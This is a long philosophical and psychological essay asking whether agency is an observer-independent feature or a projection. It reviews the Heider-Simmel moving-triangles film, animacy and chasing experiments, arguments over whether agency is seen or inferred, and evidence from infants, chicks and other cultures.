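# Is agency a real feature of the world or something observers project onto moving things?

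## The film of moving triangles and the question it raises

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer what happens toward a goal by its own activity, and an agent is a system with this capacity. People are the standard example. Most of us would add dogs and crows, some would add bacteria or computer programs, and hardly anyone would add a rock rolling downhill. Philosophers disagree about what else agency requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* covers a wide range of uses. In a very broad sense, anything that changes something else is an agent, so agents are virtually everywhere. In the usual narrow sense, only a being that can act intentionally is an agent. Some proposals fall between these and describe a "minimal" agency that needs no mental representations. The definition given here also falls in between, since it excludes the rolling rock but leaves open whether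 a bacterium is an agent.

People disagree about whether certain systems are agents regardless of who is watching, or whether "agent" is a category that minds impose on certain kinds of motion. The usual illustration of the problem is a short silent film. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College, reported their experiments with it in a paper that has been cited more than 3,000 times, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* (Ratajska, Brown and Chabris, 2020).

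### The film

To make the film described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard. They laid the figures on a glass plate and photographed them in a mirror underneath, moving them a short distance between exposures. The film lasts about two and a half minutes. The only other figure in view is a rectangle, which they called the house, with a section that opens and closes like a door.

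Heider and Simmel divided the action into twelve scenes. The large triangle moves to the house, opens the door, goes in and closes it. The small triangle and the disc appear and move around near the door. The large triangle comes out toward the small one. They fight, and the large triangle wins. During the fight, the disc moves into the house. The large triangle goes in too and shuts the door. It chases the disc around inside while the small triangle moves along the outside wall toward the door. The small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and the pair close it again. The large triangle seems to try to get out but fails to open the door, while the other two circle around outside and touch each other several times. Then the large triangle opens the door and comes out. It chases the pair twice around the house, and the pair leave the picture. Finally, the large triangle hits the walls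 several times, and they break.

"Fight", "chase" and "try" are Heider and Simmel's own words. They admitted that some of their vocabulary was anthropomorphic and kept it because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated and difficult to understand.

Heider also had a rough story in mind. *Our storytelling nature* (Gottschall, 2021) quotes Heider's 1983 autobiography, in which he recalled planning the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends and the large triangle as "a bully who intruded on them". A viewer who reports a bully is therefore picking up something a person put into the film. In this respect the film is more like a cartoon than like drifting clouds.

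### The three experiments

Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women, giving the instructions beforehand. They asked the 34 women in the first group simply to write down what happened in the film. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of animate beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen of the 34 told a connected story.

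The second group, 36 women, was told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Afterwards they answered ten questions, such as what kind of person the large triangle was and why the two triangles fought. All 36 complied, and their answers agreed closely. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three said the disc moved into the house out of fear or a need for shelter. They agreed less about the plot. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, but one viewer saw a witch trying to catch two children, and another saw an angry mother whose children had come home late.

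The 44 women in the third group saw the film backward and answered four of the same questions. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. In another, a husband and wife argued over their child.

Only the first experiment tests whether people describe the shapes as agents unprompted, because the instructions in the other two presupposed persons. Gottschall's statement that 97 per cent of the 114 viewers saw a story combines prompted and unprompted responses, and it overlooks that many in the first group reported actions without a connected story. Prompting affects what viewers report. When Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024) re-created the film for *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, about half of viewers' statements after an uninstructed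 viewing had no social content, compared with about a quarter after the experimenters encouraged them to imagine the shapes as humans.

Heider and Simmel set out to learn how viewers' responses depend on the stimulus, not whether those responses were right. They complained that earlier work on how people perceive one another had dwelt on the correctness of judgments. They modeled their study on research into the perception of movement, in which psychologists ask what conditions on a screen make people see motion. Their paper therefore provides evidence about what makes something look like an agent, but no theory of what makes it one.

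### One triangle bumps another

The fight breaks down into a simpler event, in which the large triangle moves quickly toward the small one and stops when they touch. At that moment the small triangle starts to move in the same direction. Psychologists who follow the Belgian researcher Albert Michotte call this pattern launching. They distinguish it from entraining, in which the objects stay in contact after they meet and move on together (Kominsky, Li and Carey, 2022, *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*).

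A viewer can take the bump as a collision, in which the large triangle strikes the small one and passes on its motion, as one billiard ball does to another. She can also take it as a push, in which the large triangle drives the small one back because it wants the small one out of the way. The shapes, paths and speeds on the screen are the same under both readings, but the second adds a goal and something that has that goal.

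In the fight scene, Heider and Simmel reported both a strong sense of kinetic energy passing from one triangle to the other and that we seem to perceive that the large triangle wants to hurt the small one when it hits it. They then tried to work out how viewers decide which figure a movement comes from. For a blow, the order of events is enough, so when the film runs backward, the small triangle hits the large one. Order doesn't settle the question for the door, because the door and the figure touching it move at the same time. Yet their viewers always saw the figure as moving the door, whichever way the film ran.

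Their explanation was that the door never moves unless something touches it, whereas the triangles and the disc move by themselves throughout. They predicted that if the door had moved alone elsewhere in the film and the triangle never had, people would see the door push the triangle. Context also matters when one figure moves behind another without touching it. If a dog runs behind a rabbit, a viewer will see a chase, but if a small rabbit runs behind a big one, she will see the big one leading. So apparent agency depends partly on what a figure has done before and what surrounds it, as well as on its current motion.

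However, the cardboard triangles never collided or pushed each other. Heider and Simmel moved each piece between exposures, so no energy passed from one triangle to the other. The film creates an illusion of impact as well as purpose, and few people would conclude from the illusion of impact that billiard balls never really collide.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

One question about observers is whether they see agency or judge that it is there. A viewer might see a chase as directly as she sees that the triangle has three sides, or she might see only movement and conclude that "chase" is the best description of it. We cannot tell which from the 1944 reports, because the women wrote them after two showings and with no time limit, and Heider and Simmel used the word "perception" for every cognitive process that follows a stimulus, including judgment. Vision scientists later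 designed experiments to distinguish seeing from judging.

These shapes are not agents. They have no goals and do not cause their own movements. If someone had glued the door shut, the large triangle would not have looked for another way out. Heider and Simmel would have had to photograph a new sequence to show it doing so. An account of agency that counts the triangles as agents must explain why.

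The question is whether people, cats and perhaps single cells are agents regardless of how observers see them. In *Life with purpose*, a short comment on an essay by the science writer Philip Ball, Downes (2022) mentions macrophages, a kind of white blood cell, alongside moving geometric shapes. People assign agency to both, and Downes asks whether agency exists in the world or whether we create it in our minds and attribute it to things. The film alone cannot settle this. It shows that people can attribute agency where there is none, but concluding from this that all agency is projected requires further premises.

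Explaining how people come to attribute agency to things doesn't settle whether the agency is real. People might see it directly and be right, as they usually are about the shapes of things, or be wrong, as when they see a face in the moon. They might instead infer it and be right, as a doctor can be when she infers an infection from a fever, or be wrong, as people were when they explained thunder by an angry god.

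The same distinction applies to the claim that agency is a "cognitive primitive", a category that the mind starts with or applies automatically rather than building it out of other concepts by reasoning. That claim describes the observer's mind, whereas realism about agency is a claim about the systems observed. The two conflict only if one adds a premise that needs its own defence, for example that categories of this kind never correspond to anything outside the mind. A category can be simple for the person who uses it and still pick out something complicated. Children can feel that a stove is hot without any theory of heat, even though the heat is molecular motion. Minds might even have a ready-made category of agents because agents exist and being slow to notice them is dangerous. That possibility does not establish realism either, since a category could be useful without being accurate.

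### Heider's own view

Heider was interested in how people attribute agency, and he held a realist view of perception. He wrote his dissertation under the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who had raised a puzzle for the theory that we perceive objects by inferring the causes of our sensations. Reisenzein and Rudolph illustrate the puzzle with a stone in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*. The sun, the stone and the light that reaches the eye all help to cause the sensation, so why do we see the stone and not the sun or the light? Heider answered in 1926 that parts of the environment differ in stability and causal power. Things are relatively stable "centers of causality" that determine what happens around them, while media, such as light, carry the effects of things and have little influence of their own. He held that we perceive a thing by working back to it through the medium.

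Heider treats persons as a special case of this. In his view they are centres of causality, as stones are, but more active and complex, and we perceive a person by working back from movements to the beliefs and desires behind them. In the 1944 paper, Heider and Simmel apply this idea to the film. The viewer connects a series of movements by attributing them to a constant figure with a lasting motive, as a train passenger makes sense of the changing view by reference to distant objects.

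Shang, Dong and Chen (2025), in *The rediscovery of Fritz Heider's early social cognition*, read Heider as a realist who thought that what we perceive ultimately depends on structure in the objects. They also point out that he assumed the difference between persons and things without analysing it. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to draw a theory of agency from his work, because that difference is most of what such a theory has to explain.

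Heider did not think that attributions are always correct. *Balance Theory, Unit Relations, and Attribution* (Crandall, Silvia and colleagues, 2007) quotes a passage in which he called attribution "often an adequate description of what happens". In his 1958 book, he argued that psychologists must study common-sense psychology "regardless of whether its assumptions and principles prove valid", because people's reactions to one another depend on it.

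### What it would mean for agency to be real

Projection is treating a feature of one's own response as if it belonged to the thing observed, as when someone who feels gloomy calls the landscape gloomy. Heider and Simmel used the word when they remarked that the reports on the reversed film showed "presumably, more projection" than those on the forward one. They were comparing how much different viewers had read into an ambiguous picture. That is a much weaker claim than the philosophical thesis that there is no agency except what observers read into things.

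A feature is observer-independent, rather than projected, if a system has it whatever anyone perceives or believes about that system. A stone's mass is observer-independent, whereas a banknote's value depends on people treating it as money. Realists often say "mind-independent" instead, but that phrase can mislead when applied to agency, since many agents have minds of their own. A woman planning a journey uses her beliefs and wishes, so if "mind-independent" meant "involving no mind", human agency would be unreal by definition. The relevant question is whether her agency depends on an observer's mind. Would she still be planning her journey if nobody were watching, or if everyone who saw her took her for a waxwork? Pain is similar in that it needs the sufferer's mind but does not depend on what a bystander thinks.

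People also observe themselves, which complicates the question. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their own motives and care which ones they act on. If he was right, some of a person's attitudes toward herself help make her the kind of agent she is. Those attitudes are part of the system being studied, so the test of observer-independence, which concerns what onlookers think, does not apply to them.

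After citing the film, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns to the question of when it is appropriate to explain behaviour by mental states, and on this the main accounts of agency part ways:

- On the projection view, agency is a feature of observers' responses that they mistake for a feature of the things they watch.
- On the standard theory in the philosophy of action, an agent is a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its movements in the right way, so an attribution is correct only if those inner states exist.
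- The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system is an agent if assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, a strategy he calls the intentional stance, predicts its behaviour well, and that such success can reveal a "real pattern", a regularity that allows a description shorter than a full listing of the data.
- On organisational accounts, agency consists in how a system is built and maintains itself, so a living cell might qualify where a perfect animation of its movements would not.
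- On frame-relative accounts, the question has no answer until someone has chosen where the system's boundary lies, which variables to track, what its goal is and what counts as adapting to a change.

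## Whether agency is seen or inferred

Someone watching the triangles can't tell by introspection whether she sees a chase or only judges that there is one, because a fast enough judgment feels like seeing. So psychologists look for signs of visual processing known from less disputed cases, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The illusion appears at once and without effort, and it persists even after the viewer measures the lines. It also depends closely on the drawing, so changing the arrowheads changes its strength. No single sign is conclusive, since reading a familiar word is also fast and hard to suppress, though it takes years to learn.

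Psychologists use the word "animacy" for the appearance of being alive or self-moved, so a display can have animacy even if nothing in it is alive.

### Michotte's launching displays

Albert Michotte, who named the launching pattern, argued that people see causation directly instead of inferring it, though he did not make this argument about agency. In *The Perception of Causality* (1946), he described displays in which one small square launches another, as the large triangle launches the small one in the film. Viewers typically report that the first square pushed the second.

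Small changes destroy this impression. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023), a review of research on motion displays, Michotte found that the push looks weaker as the pause between contact and movement grows, and that it disappears when the pause exceeds 140 milliseconds. Leaving a gap between the squares also removes it. A visual mechanism tuned to collisions would be sensitive to such a short pause, but a person reasoning about causes would have no obvious reason to be, because many real causes act after a delay.

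Speed also affects what viewers see. If the second square leaves at about twice the speed of the first, they see what Michotte called triggering instead of a push, and the second square sometimes seems to move by itself. In 1968, the Italian psychologists Kanizsa and Vicario made the second square much faster than that and started it before the first had arrived. Viewers said that the second square was running away, and some added that it was afraid.

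Michotte overstated how uniform these impressions are. He mostly tested himself, his colleagues and his students, and later researchers found that only 65 to 85 per cent of people report a push the first time they see the display.

In 1992, Schlottmann and Shanks separated what people see in such displays from what they conclude. The second square always moved just as a brief colour change ended, but the first square arrived at that moment only on some trials, so the colour change better predicted the movement. People still reported seeing a push whenever the first square arrived on time, but when asked what really made the second square move, they chose the colour change. They saw one cause while believing in another, just as people who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal still see them as unequal. However, the experiment tested causation, so it does not show whether people also see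 animacy or only infer it.

### What makes a shape look alive

Michotte also showed people a rectangle that stretched and contracted as it moved. Without prompting, they described a crawling animal. Researchers have since found that an object tends to look alive if it starts moving with nothing touching it, or if it suddenly changes speed or direction. Szego and Rutherford found that faster objects look more alive than slower ones, even when the difference in speed is an illusion, and that rising dots look more alive than falling ones. A disc looks as if it is jumping when it bounces back with more energy than a ball could have.

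In all these cases, the object seems to draw on a hidden source of energy. In the early 1980s, Stewart used a ball moving among fixed bars to test whether this is enough to make something look alive. Her viewers disagreed about many of the paths that should have looked alive if it were. Only three kinds of movement reliably did: starting from rest, turning to avoid a collision, and heading straight for a goal. Whether a start from rest looks alive also depends on what surrounds the object, since the first square in a launching display starts from rest and doesn't look alive.

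Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman then removed the surroundings, and in displays published in 2000 they showed a single white shape moving across an empty dark screen. It travelled at a constant speed for 375 milliseconds, changed speed and direction simultaneously, and continued for another 375 milliseconds. This was enough to make it look alive, and sharper turns and higher final speeds strengthened the impression. Viewers often described the shape as heading for a goal somewhere off the screen.

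Tremoulet and Feldman used three versions of the shape: a dot, a rectangle that turned so that its long axis always pointed the way it was going, and a rectangle that kept its original orientation after the change of direction and so slid partly sideways. The turning rectangle looked most alive, followed by the dot, while most people didn't see the sliding rectangle as alive at all. Yet the dot and the sliding rectangle followed the same paths at the same speeds, so any gain in energy was the same for both. Hidden energy therefore can't be the whole explanation. Most animals travel head first, and viewers seem to be sensitive to whether a shape does.

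A single added object can remove the effect. *Motion context and animacy* replicates the result with the dot, then adds a stationary rectangle. If the dot changes course just as it reaches the rectangle, viewers tend not to see the change as the dot's own doing, whether or not it leaves at the angle expected from a bounce. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, also found that surroundings can strengthen or weaken the impression. In the simplest of their three experiments, they varied only the position of one static dot relative to the moving object's path. Viewers' attributions of animacy tracked their attributions of intention, and Tremoulet and Feldman concluded that taking something to be alive may require crediting it with some minimal mental capacity.

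Such results don't decide between two views of how people recognise these events. The psychologist Lance Rips has defended the view that people match the events to schemas in long-term memory, which the results might seem to favour. Scholl and Tremoulet hold that the impressions are largely perceptual. Perception could also depend on context in this way, because the rectangle is on the screen too, and the visual system takes account of surroundings when it works out size and depth.

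A more serious problem with the method is that the viewers' ratings and descriptions can reflect either what they saw or what they thought the display was meant to show.

### Chasing and the wolfpack

Tao Gao, Brian Scholl and their colleagues avoided this problem by giving people tasks they could fail. In experiments published in 2009, several shapes moved about a screen while one, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". Participants had to detect the chase. The experimenters varied what they called chasing subtlety, the maximum angle between the wolf's heading and a straight line to the sheep. At zero degrees, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep. Above 30 degrees, participants couldn't detect the chase, even though the wolf was still pursuing the sheep to a significant degree.

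The wolfpack effect, which Gao, McCarthy and Scholl reported in 2010, is the opposite case, in which people see a chase that isn't happening. In the experiment, as Westfall describes it in *Perceiving Agency*, the participant steers a cursor around a screen on which chevrons, shaped like arrowheads, move at random. The chevrons seem to be hunting the cursor if they keep turning to point at it, but not if they always point at right angles to it, even though their movement is random in both cases.

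In the fourth experiment, participants had to avoid both the chevrons and a bright red wolf that really was chasing them. They did best when the chevrons pointed at right angles to the cursor, worse when they pointed at the wolf, and worst when they pointed at the cursor. The direction a chevron pointed didn't predict where it would go next, so participants had every reason to ignore it, but they evidently couldn't. This is better evidence of automatic processing than any rating. However, the result with the wolf as target complicates the interpretation, because it suggests that many shapes pointing at one thing are distracting even when that thing isn't the participant's cursor.

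Finding a chase in a crowded display still takes effort. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* found that adding objects to the display slowed the search for chasing objects twice as much as the search for objects of identical colour, so chases don't pop out. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task*, which tests a model based on attention, describes the task as demanding and its mechanisms as poorly understood. This evidence counts against the idea that the visual system picks out every agent without effort. It doesn't show that people detect a chase by reasoning, because searching for a particular combination of colour and shape can also take effort. The wolfpack display may be a special case, since all the chevrons point at the object the participant is already attending to.

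van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016), in *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, asked whether vision also makes assumptions about what can be alive. We rarely see a living thing that is attached to a larger, lifeless whole. They compared detection of a chase between separate discs with detection when discs were connected, and concluded that people detect chasing between whole objects. Connecting lines can weaken the impression of animacy. Yet a leashed dog that lurches about as it chases a cat looks perfectly alive. Tang, Xu and colleagues use this example to argue that viewers infer animacy by taking account of physical constraints on the agent.

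Agency could be both seen and inferred. The visual system works out depth from flat images by relying on assumptions that the viewer can't inspect or switch off, and we still say that she sees depth. Researchers dispute whether the process that identifies one moving shape as chasing another belongs to vision in this sense or to the viewer's general thinking, where what she knows could change the result.

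### Slowing the film down

In *Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the contributions of perception and thought by playing displays at half speed. Research suggests that what we experience as the present lasts about three seconds, so they reasoned that a movement lasting longer than that should be harder to perceive but no harder to reason about afterwards.

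Tang and colleagues had participants watch clips at normal or half speed while concentrating on a visual search task, then asked them a surprise question. Some clips resembled the moving-triangles film, and the question was about actions such as stalking or arguing. In others, an agent moved among three food trucks, and participants had to work out which truck it preferred. At half speed, accuracy fell on questions about actions but showed no difference on questions about preferences. Tang and colleagues concluded that recognising an action depends more on perception, and that working out a desire may depend more on general reasoning.

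The result fits the everyday experience of seeing at once that someone is running after a bus but needing to think about why. However, faster objects look more alive, so slowing the film may have weakened the cues as well as lengthening the clips. The lack of a difference in the preference task is also hard to interpret without knowing how small a difference the task could have detected.

People may also differ in how readily they see agents. In *Chasing the supernatural*, Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) link the perception of animacy from motion to people's spiritual experiences. Such a link would be hard to explain if the stimulus alone determined what people see. But it might arise because some people see chases more easily or because they are more willing to say they see them.

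### A visual illusion or a fast thought

Westfall argues that the impression of animacy is visual because it behaves like other visual impressions across many kinds of experiment. When two photographs appear side by side and only one contains an animal, people can move their eyes toward the animal in about 120 milliseconds. In a different experiment, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds to look toward a diamond of a known colour, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. People notice changes to animals and people in a scene more easily than changes to plants or artefacts. They also respond faster to events at an object that has just changed direction without hitting anything. Each finding might have some other explanation, but Westfall's argument rests on how many of them support the same conclusion.

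Helton (2017), in *Visually Perceiving the Intentions of Others*, takes a different route. She considers the impression that the small shapes in the 1944 film are fleeing from the large triangle, and she argues as follows:

1. A typical viewer represents the small shapes as fleeing.
2. Her evidence, taken as a whole, tells her that they are not, because she knows what an animation is.
3. Her impression neither fades nor disappears in response to this evidence.
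4. So, probably, there is at least one kind of evidence that cannot rationally change the impression.

Helton calls such an impression unrevisable. She concludes that the impression of fleeing is a visual illusion, because visual illusions are typically unrevisable and thoughts are not, except for abnormal ones such as delusions.

Her main opponents think that we see only shapes, colours and movements, and that a thought about fleeing follows so quickly that we don't notice the step. Helton accepts that this would feel the same as seeing the fleeing itself. She gives the example of a puzzle that asks, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is five minutes, but most people immediately think "100 minutes", without any sense of having worked it out.

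Helton replies that people can revise even these fast thoughts. In a study by Thompson and Johnson, people who gave a wrong intuitive answer tended to feel less confident in it, and less confident people spent longer on a second attempt and changed their answers more often. She takes this to show that the mind has a mechanism for checking fast thoughts against evidence. The changed answers weren't always better, but she attributes this to the difficulty of the problems.

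The weak point in her argument is the step from 3 to 4. Helton admits that a wrong intuitive answer can persist after someone learns it is wrong, but she says it is still a thought because the person could have revised it. A defender of the fast-thought view can say the same about the fleeing triangles. To rule this out, she needs evidence that viewers can't lose the impression, not just that they usually keep it. She points out that researchers who have watched the film countless times still see fleeing. She also cites a study in which both Germans and the Shuar, hunter-horticulturalists with little exposure to animation, saw such displays as animate, so the impression is unlikely to be a habit learned from cartoons. This is good evidence that the impression is persistent, but most of it comes from what people report, and few of them were trying to get rid of the impression.

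### What vision represents, if it represents more than motion

Even if the impression is visual, it might not be an impression of agency. The visual system may register only that many shapes are pointing the same way, and the viewer may then judge that they are hunting. Westfall calls this view deflationist and says that its simplest form fails to explain why the visual system treats such different patterns as a single class. A deflationist can answer that vision represents a long list of alternatives, such as crawling, swerving without contact, or pointing at the cursor. No experiment on the cues alone could refute this, because the list includes whatever cues produce the effect. The philosopher Fred Dretske noted that one can always redescribe a detector's function in this way.

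Westfall answers by appealing to the purpose of the detection. On several leading theories of mental representation, what a state represents depends on its purpose or on how the rest of the mind uses it. An animal gains a great deal from tracking predators, prey and members of its own species, but nothing from tracking the items on the list for their own sake. Westfall concedes that this won't persuade people who hold other theories of representation.

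Westfall concludes that we see agents, by which he means things that perceive and want. Life would be worth tracking too, but plants rarely look animate. In one study, even biology professors under time pressure tended to classify moving artefacts as alive and plants as not alive. The category we see can't be a kind of movement either, since a deer standing still can startle a hiker. Seeing an agent prompts us to work out what it wants, but we can see the agent without seeing its intentions.

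Helton thinks we see intentions, at least in basic cases such as fleeing and chasing. If a squirrel scampers unnoticed behind a jogger, the jogger is moving away from the squirrel but not fleeing from it, because she doesn't intend to evade it. An intention to evade is therefore part of what fleeing is, as anyone can work out with a moment's thought. Helton adds that if one feature is part of what another consists in, and this is easy to grasp by reflection, then perceiving the whole feature includes perceiving the part. On this principle, a person who sees a square thereby sees a closed figure, and a person who sees the small shapes as fleeing thereby sees them as intending to evade.

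Westfall objects that ease of reflection comes in degrees, while a person either sees something or doesn't, and it is hard to say where to draw the line. He also distinguishes having a feature visually presented from seeing that something is the case with the help of what one knows. In the second sense, someone can see that a fuel tank is empty by looking at the gauge, without seeing inside the tank. He allows that we may see intentions in this sense, but says it doesn't follow that vision presents them.

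### Experiments that could decide

To distinguish vision from fast thinking, researchers could adapt Schlottmann and Shanks's design to chasing. They might convince participants that a hidden mechanism makes the chevrons turn, then measure both what participants say and how well they avoid the wolf. If the explanation changed what participants said but the chevrons still disrupted their steering, the disruption would be hard to attribute to a thought about hunting. If the disruption disappeared too, that would support the fast-thought view.

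An impression of agency that survived a change of belief would not count against deflationism, since a mere sensitivity to pointing could survive it too. A better test would use adaptation, the process by which staring at a waterfall makes nearby rocks seem to drift upward. Suppose watching crawling rectangles for several minutes made a separate display of pointing chevrons look less alive. The two displays share no obvious pattern of movement, so a common category would be a natural explanation. A deflationist could still list the patterns in that category, but would have to explain why the visual system groups them together. If adaptation never carried over from one kind of cue to another, the case for a single visual category of agents would be much weaker.

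### What this means for whether agency is real

If Westfall and Helton are right that we see agency, that doesn't make it a projection, any more than seeing size and shape makes them projections. Vision gets the length of lines wrong in the Müller-Lyer illusion, but lines still have length. On Helton's account, the film is the same kind of illusion. We see the shapes as having an intention, which would be accurate only if they really had it, and they don't. The same kind of visual experience could be accurate when we see a cat run away from an overly friendly toddler.

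Even if vision represents agency, it wouldn't follow that agency is real. Vision represents colour too, and philosophers still disagree about whether colours exist independently of observers. Westfall's argument can't settle the matter, because one of its premises is that there were agents worth detecting. Someone who thinks agency is projected could reply that our ancestors needed to know whether a thing was likely to bite, and that such things just look like agents to us.

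We can check perceived length against a ruler. The chasing experiments allow a similar but more limited check, because the experimenters know how they programmed each shape. The red wolf changes course when the cursor moves, whereas the chevrons only turn to face the cursor and would follow the same kind of random path wherever it went. In the 2009 displays, people missed a real pursuit when the wolf's subtlety was above 30 degrees, while in the wolfpack displays they saw pursuit by chevrons that weren't pursuing anything. At least one ingredient of agency, the adjustment of movement to a target, therefore doesn't depend on how things look. It is less clear that a few lines of code for following a cursor amount to having a goal, and someone who thinks goals exist only as observers' interpretations can accept all these results.

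## What makes agency a cognitive primitive

People see a crawling rectangle, a bouncing disc and a swarm of chevrons as agents, though these displays have little else in common. Many psychologists think this category, agency, is a cognitive primitive. By this they may mean that infants have the category before they could have learned it, that other species and distant cultures share it, that the brain has mechanisms devoted to it, or that nobody can define it in simpler terms.

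A category can pass some of these tests and fail others. Part of the visual cortex specialises in written words, for example, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old and every reader has to learn it. According to Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, infants are born with a few specialised systems for thinking about objects, number, space and agents. The theory implies that agency is early, widely shared and handled by its own mechanisms, but leaves open whether agency has a definition.

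### Infants and pointless jumps

Infants can't report what they see, so researchers measure how long they look. When a film repeats, infants look at it less and less. If they then look longer at a changed film, they probably find it new or unexpected.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), used this method with a film simpler than Heider and Simmel's. Infants watched a small circle approach a large one, jump over a barrier between them, and stop beside it. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier and showed two new films. In one, the small circle jumped as before, though nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the pointless jump, even though the straight path was the new movement. If they had learned only how the circle moves, they should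 have looked longer at the straight path. Other infants had first watched the same jumps with the barrier out of the way, so that jumping never served a purpose, and they showed no such preference.

The result suggests that twelve-month-olds expect the circle to reach its goal efficiently. The same group extended the claim to nine-month-olds. Their *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) discusses what infants attribute to such a shape, using two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its goal, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. The paper argues that infants first explain actions by goals alone and later include wants. If so, infants have a category for things that steer toward goals before they have a category for things with minds.

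Amanda Woodward tested younger infants with a real hand in 1998. The infants watched a person reach for one of two toys, and then the experimenters swapped the toys' positions. The hand next reached either to the same place for the other toy or along a new path for the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, so they had apparently registered what the person was reaching for more than how her arm moved. They didn't do this when a rod touched the toy. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern, and six-month-olds showed it for a hand but not for a mechanical claw.

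Infants may know more about hands than about claws. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave three-month-olds, who are too young to pick things up, mittens that stuck to toys. After a few minutes of practice, the infants responded to a change of goal as older infants do. Infants without practice did not, so the others seem to have learned from it. But Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) found that three-month-olds with no such practice look longer at an inefficient reach than an efficient one if the reach changes the object on contact. The effect disappeared when a short gap and delay separated the reach from the change, much as a pause stops people from seeing a push in Michotte's displays. It was also absent when the person only picked up the object. So infants have some expectation about efficient action before they can reach for things, though it is narrow at first and practice may extend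 it.

One well-known result with climbing shapes failed to replicate. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants who watched a shape struggle up a hill preferred a second shape that pushed it up to a third that pushed it down. A group of 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. They reported in 2025 that about 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper, roughly what chance would produce. The experiment tested whether infants prefer helpers, so they might still recognise the climber's goal without caring who helps, but the original finding is no longer good evidence that they recognise it.

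### Chicks hatched in the dark

Even a two-day-old baby has seen faces and hands. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes how researchers can avoid such prior visual experience by hatching chicks in darkness and keeping them there until the test. A newly hatched chick can walk, and in its first days it becomes attached to something that moves, normally its mother. Researchers can therefore learn what attracts it by seeing what it approaches.

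*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) describes experiments with displays in which a few points of light mark the joints of a walking animal. Chicks that had never seen anything preferred to approach the dots of a walking hen over dots that moved rigidly or at random. They were equally attracted to the dots of a walking cat, a potential predator. They seem to recognise the way vertebrates move in general, and must learn to tell one kind from another.

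Chicks also respond to some of the cues that make single shapes look alive to adults. *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* describes an experiment in which a red ball crossed a screen, speeding up a third of the way across and slowing down again at two thirds. Chicks preferred it to a ball moving at constant speed, but not when the speed changes were hidden. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reports that two later studies replicated this preference, and that chicks also prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves after being struck.

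Other results are more mixed. *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks* reports that the preference for speed changes lasts only a short period early in life. Tremoulet and Feldman found that adults are much more likely to see a rectangle as alive if it points in the direction it is moving. Chicks also liked such objects in one earlier study, but when Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023) tested a related prediction in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, the chicks showed no preference for a stable orientation, and females slightly preferred the opposite.

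These experiments also don't show that chicks recognise goals. Lemaire and Vallortigara found that chicks don't prefer pairs of shapes whose positions depend on each other, as a wolf's and a sheep's do, and that they favour pairs whose timing is unpredictable. They say nobody yet knows whether chicks can detect chasing without experience. Dogs can tell chasing from independent movement without training, but they looked longer at the chase in some experiments and at the independent shapes in others. Squirrel monkeys learned the distinction with training, and pigeons made it consistently but never reached the experimenters' standard for success. Several species are therefore sensitive to signs of life, but the evidence that they share a category of things with goals is much weaker.

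### Where cultures agree

The study of Germans and Shuar that Helton cites tested whether people could tell what moving figures intended, not only whether the figures looked alive. Barrett and colleagues (2005) had people steer figures around a screen to chase, guard or court one another, then asked other people what the figures were doing. Both Germans and Shuar judged these intentions accurately from the movements alone.

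Cultures agree less about which kinds of things have agency. Ngöbe adults in Panama attribute more agency to plants and other natural things than US students do, while the students attribute more to complex artefacts. The students tend to treat agency as a human-like capacity that requires consciousness, whereas the Ngöbe treat it as evident in how things interact. Two people might therefore agree that one dot is chasing another but disagree about whether a tree is an agent. The shared ability to recognise a chase might be a primitive on which people build different concepts of agency.

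### One mechanism or several

Lemaire and Vallortigara list areas of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes that respond when people watch moving points of light, and some of these areas also have other functions. Brain scans don't show the single detector one might expect if agency were primitive in the sense of having its own machinery.

*Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) provides better evidence that animacy itself affects visual processing. The study used visual anagrams, pictures that look like one thing in one orientation and another when rotated, so the same picture could look like an animal or an object without any change in its contours or texture. Whether it looked alive still influenced what people attended to and remembered. But the pictures don't move, so the finding concerns what looks like an animal rather than what seems to be pursuing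 something.

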